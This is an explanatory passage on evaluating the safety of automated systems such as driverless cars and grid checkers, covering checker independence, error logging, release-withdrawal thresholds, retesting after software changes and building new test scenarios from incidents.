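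The benefit depends on how independent the checker is of the doer. If the doer proposes something disastrous once in 100,000 hours and the checker misses one such proposal in 1,000, a disaster gets through once in 100 million hours. If 1 percent of the dangerous proposals come from a sensor error that also makes the checker miss them, disasters get through about once in 9 million hours, 11 times as often. Before the Iberian blackout, a grid checker that looked only for overloaded lines would have approved putting idle lines back into service, although this raised the voltage.

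Evaluating a checker requires a detailed log. A checker can fail by allowing a dangerous action or by blocking a safe one, and these errors have very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log records that an error occurred but not which kind, even a deliberately cautious analysis can give dangerously optimistic results. Unnecessary interventions are also hard to identify, because if a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

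### Withdrawal, retesting and new scenarios

Companies should set the conditions for withdrawing a release before it goes into service, because afterwards it is tempting to explain away each incident. Suppose the safety case predicts one serious crash in the first 5 million miles. The chance of four or more in that distance is 2 percent if the prediction is right and 73 percent if the true rate is five times higher. Withdrawing a release after four crashes would therefore rarely remove one that is as safe as predicted, but would miss about a quarter of those that are five times too dangerous. A threshold of three would miss only 12 percent of the dangerous releases, but would remove 8 percent of the safe ones.

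The company can't wait to count disasters that should never happen, so it also needs limits on warning signs, such as hard braking, vetoes by the checker, or the number of cars waiting for remote help. Some events should be enough to stop the service even if they happen only once. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked or restricted a Waymo deployment in the past.

Evaluators need to decide again when the software changes. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company repeats its review before safety-relevant updates, moves into entirely new areas and changes of vehicle. Evaluators should test the new version on every scenario in which an earlier one failed, and on new scenarios that its developers have never seen, since they may have tuned the software to the old ones. If a change makes the software fail in one in 1,000 of the scenarios it used to handle, a random sample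 of 3,000 of those scenarios has a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure.

Evaluators should then turn incidents into new scenarios, preferably families of variations rather than exact copies. After the San Francisco power cut, for example, they could vary the size of the outage, the number of cars and the number of remote staff, and add a failure of the mobile network. They may also need to correct the frequency of power cuts in the natural distribution $p$.

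Before anyone adjusts the simulator in response to an incident, the version that existed that day should be run on the incident. If the simulated fleet keeps moving when the real one stopped, the simulator has failed a test on an event that wasn't used to build it. Every claim in the safety case that depends on the part that failed then needs new evidence, even if the incident harmed no one.
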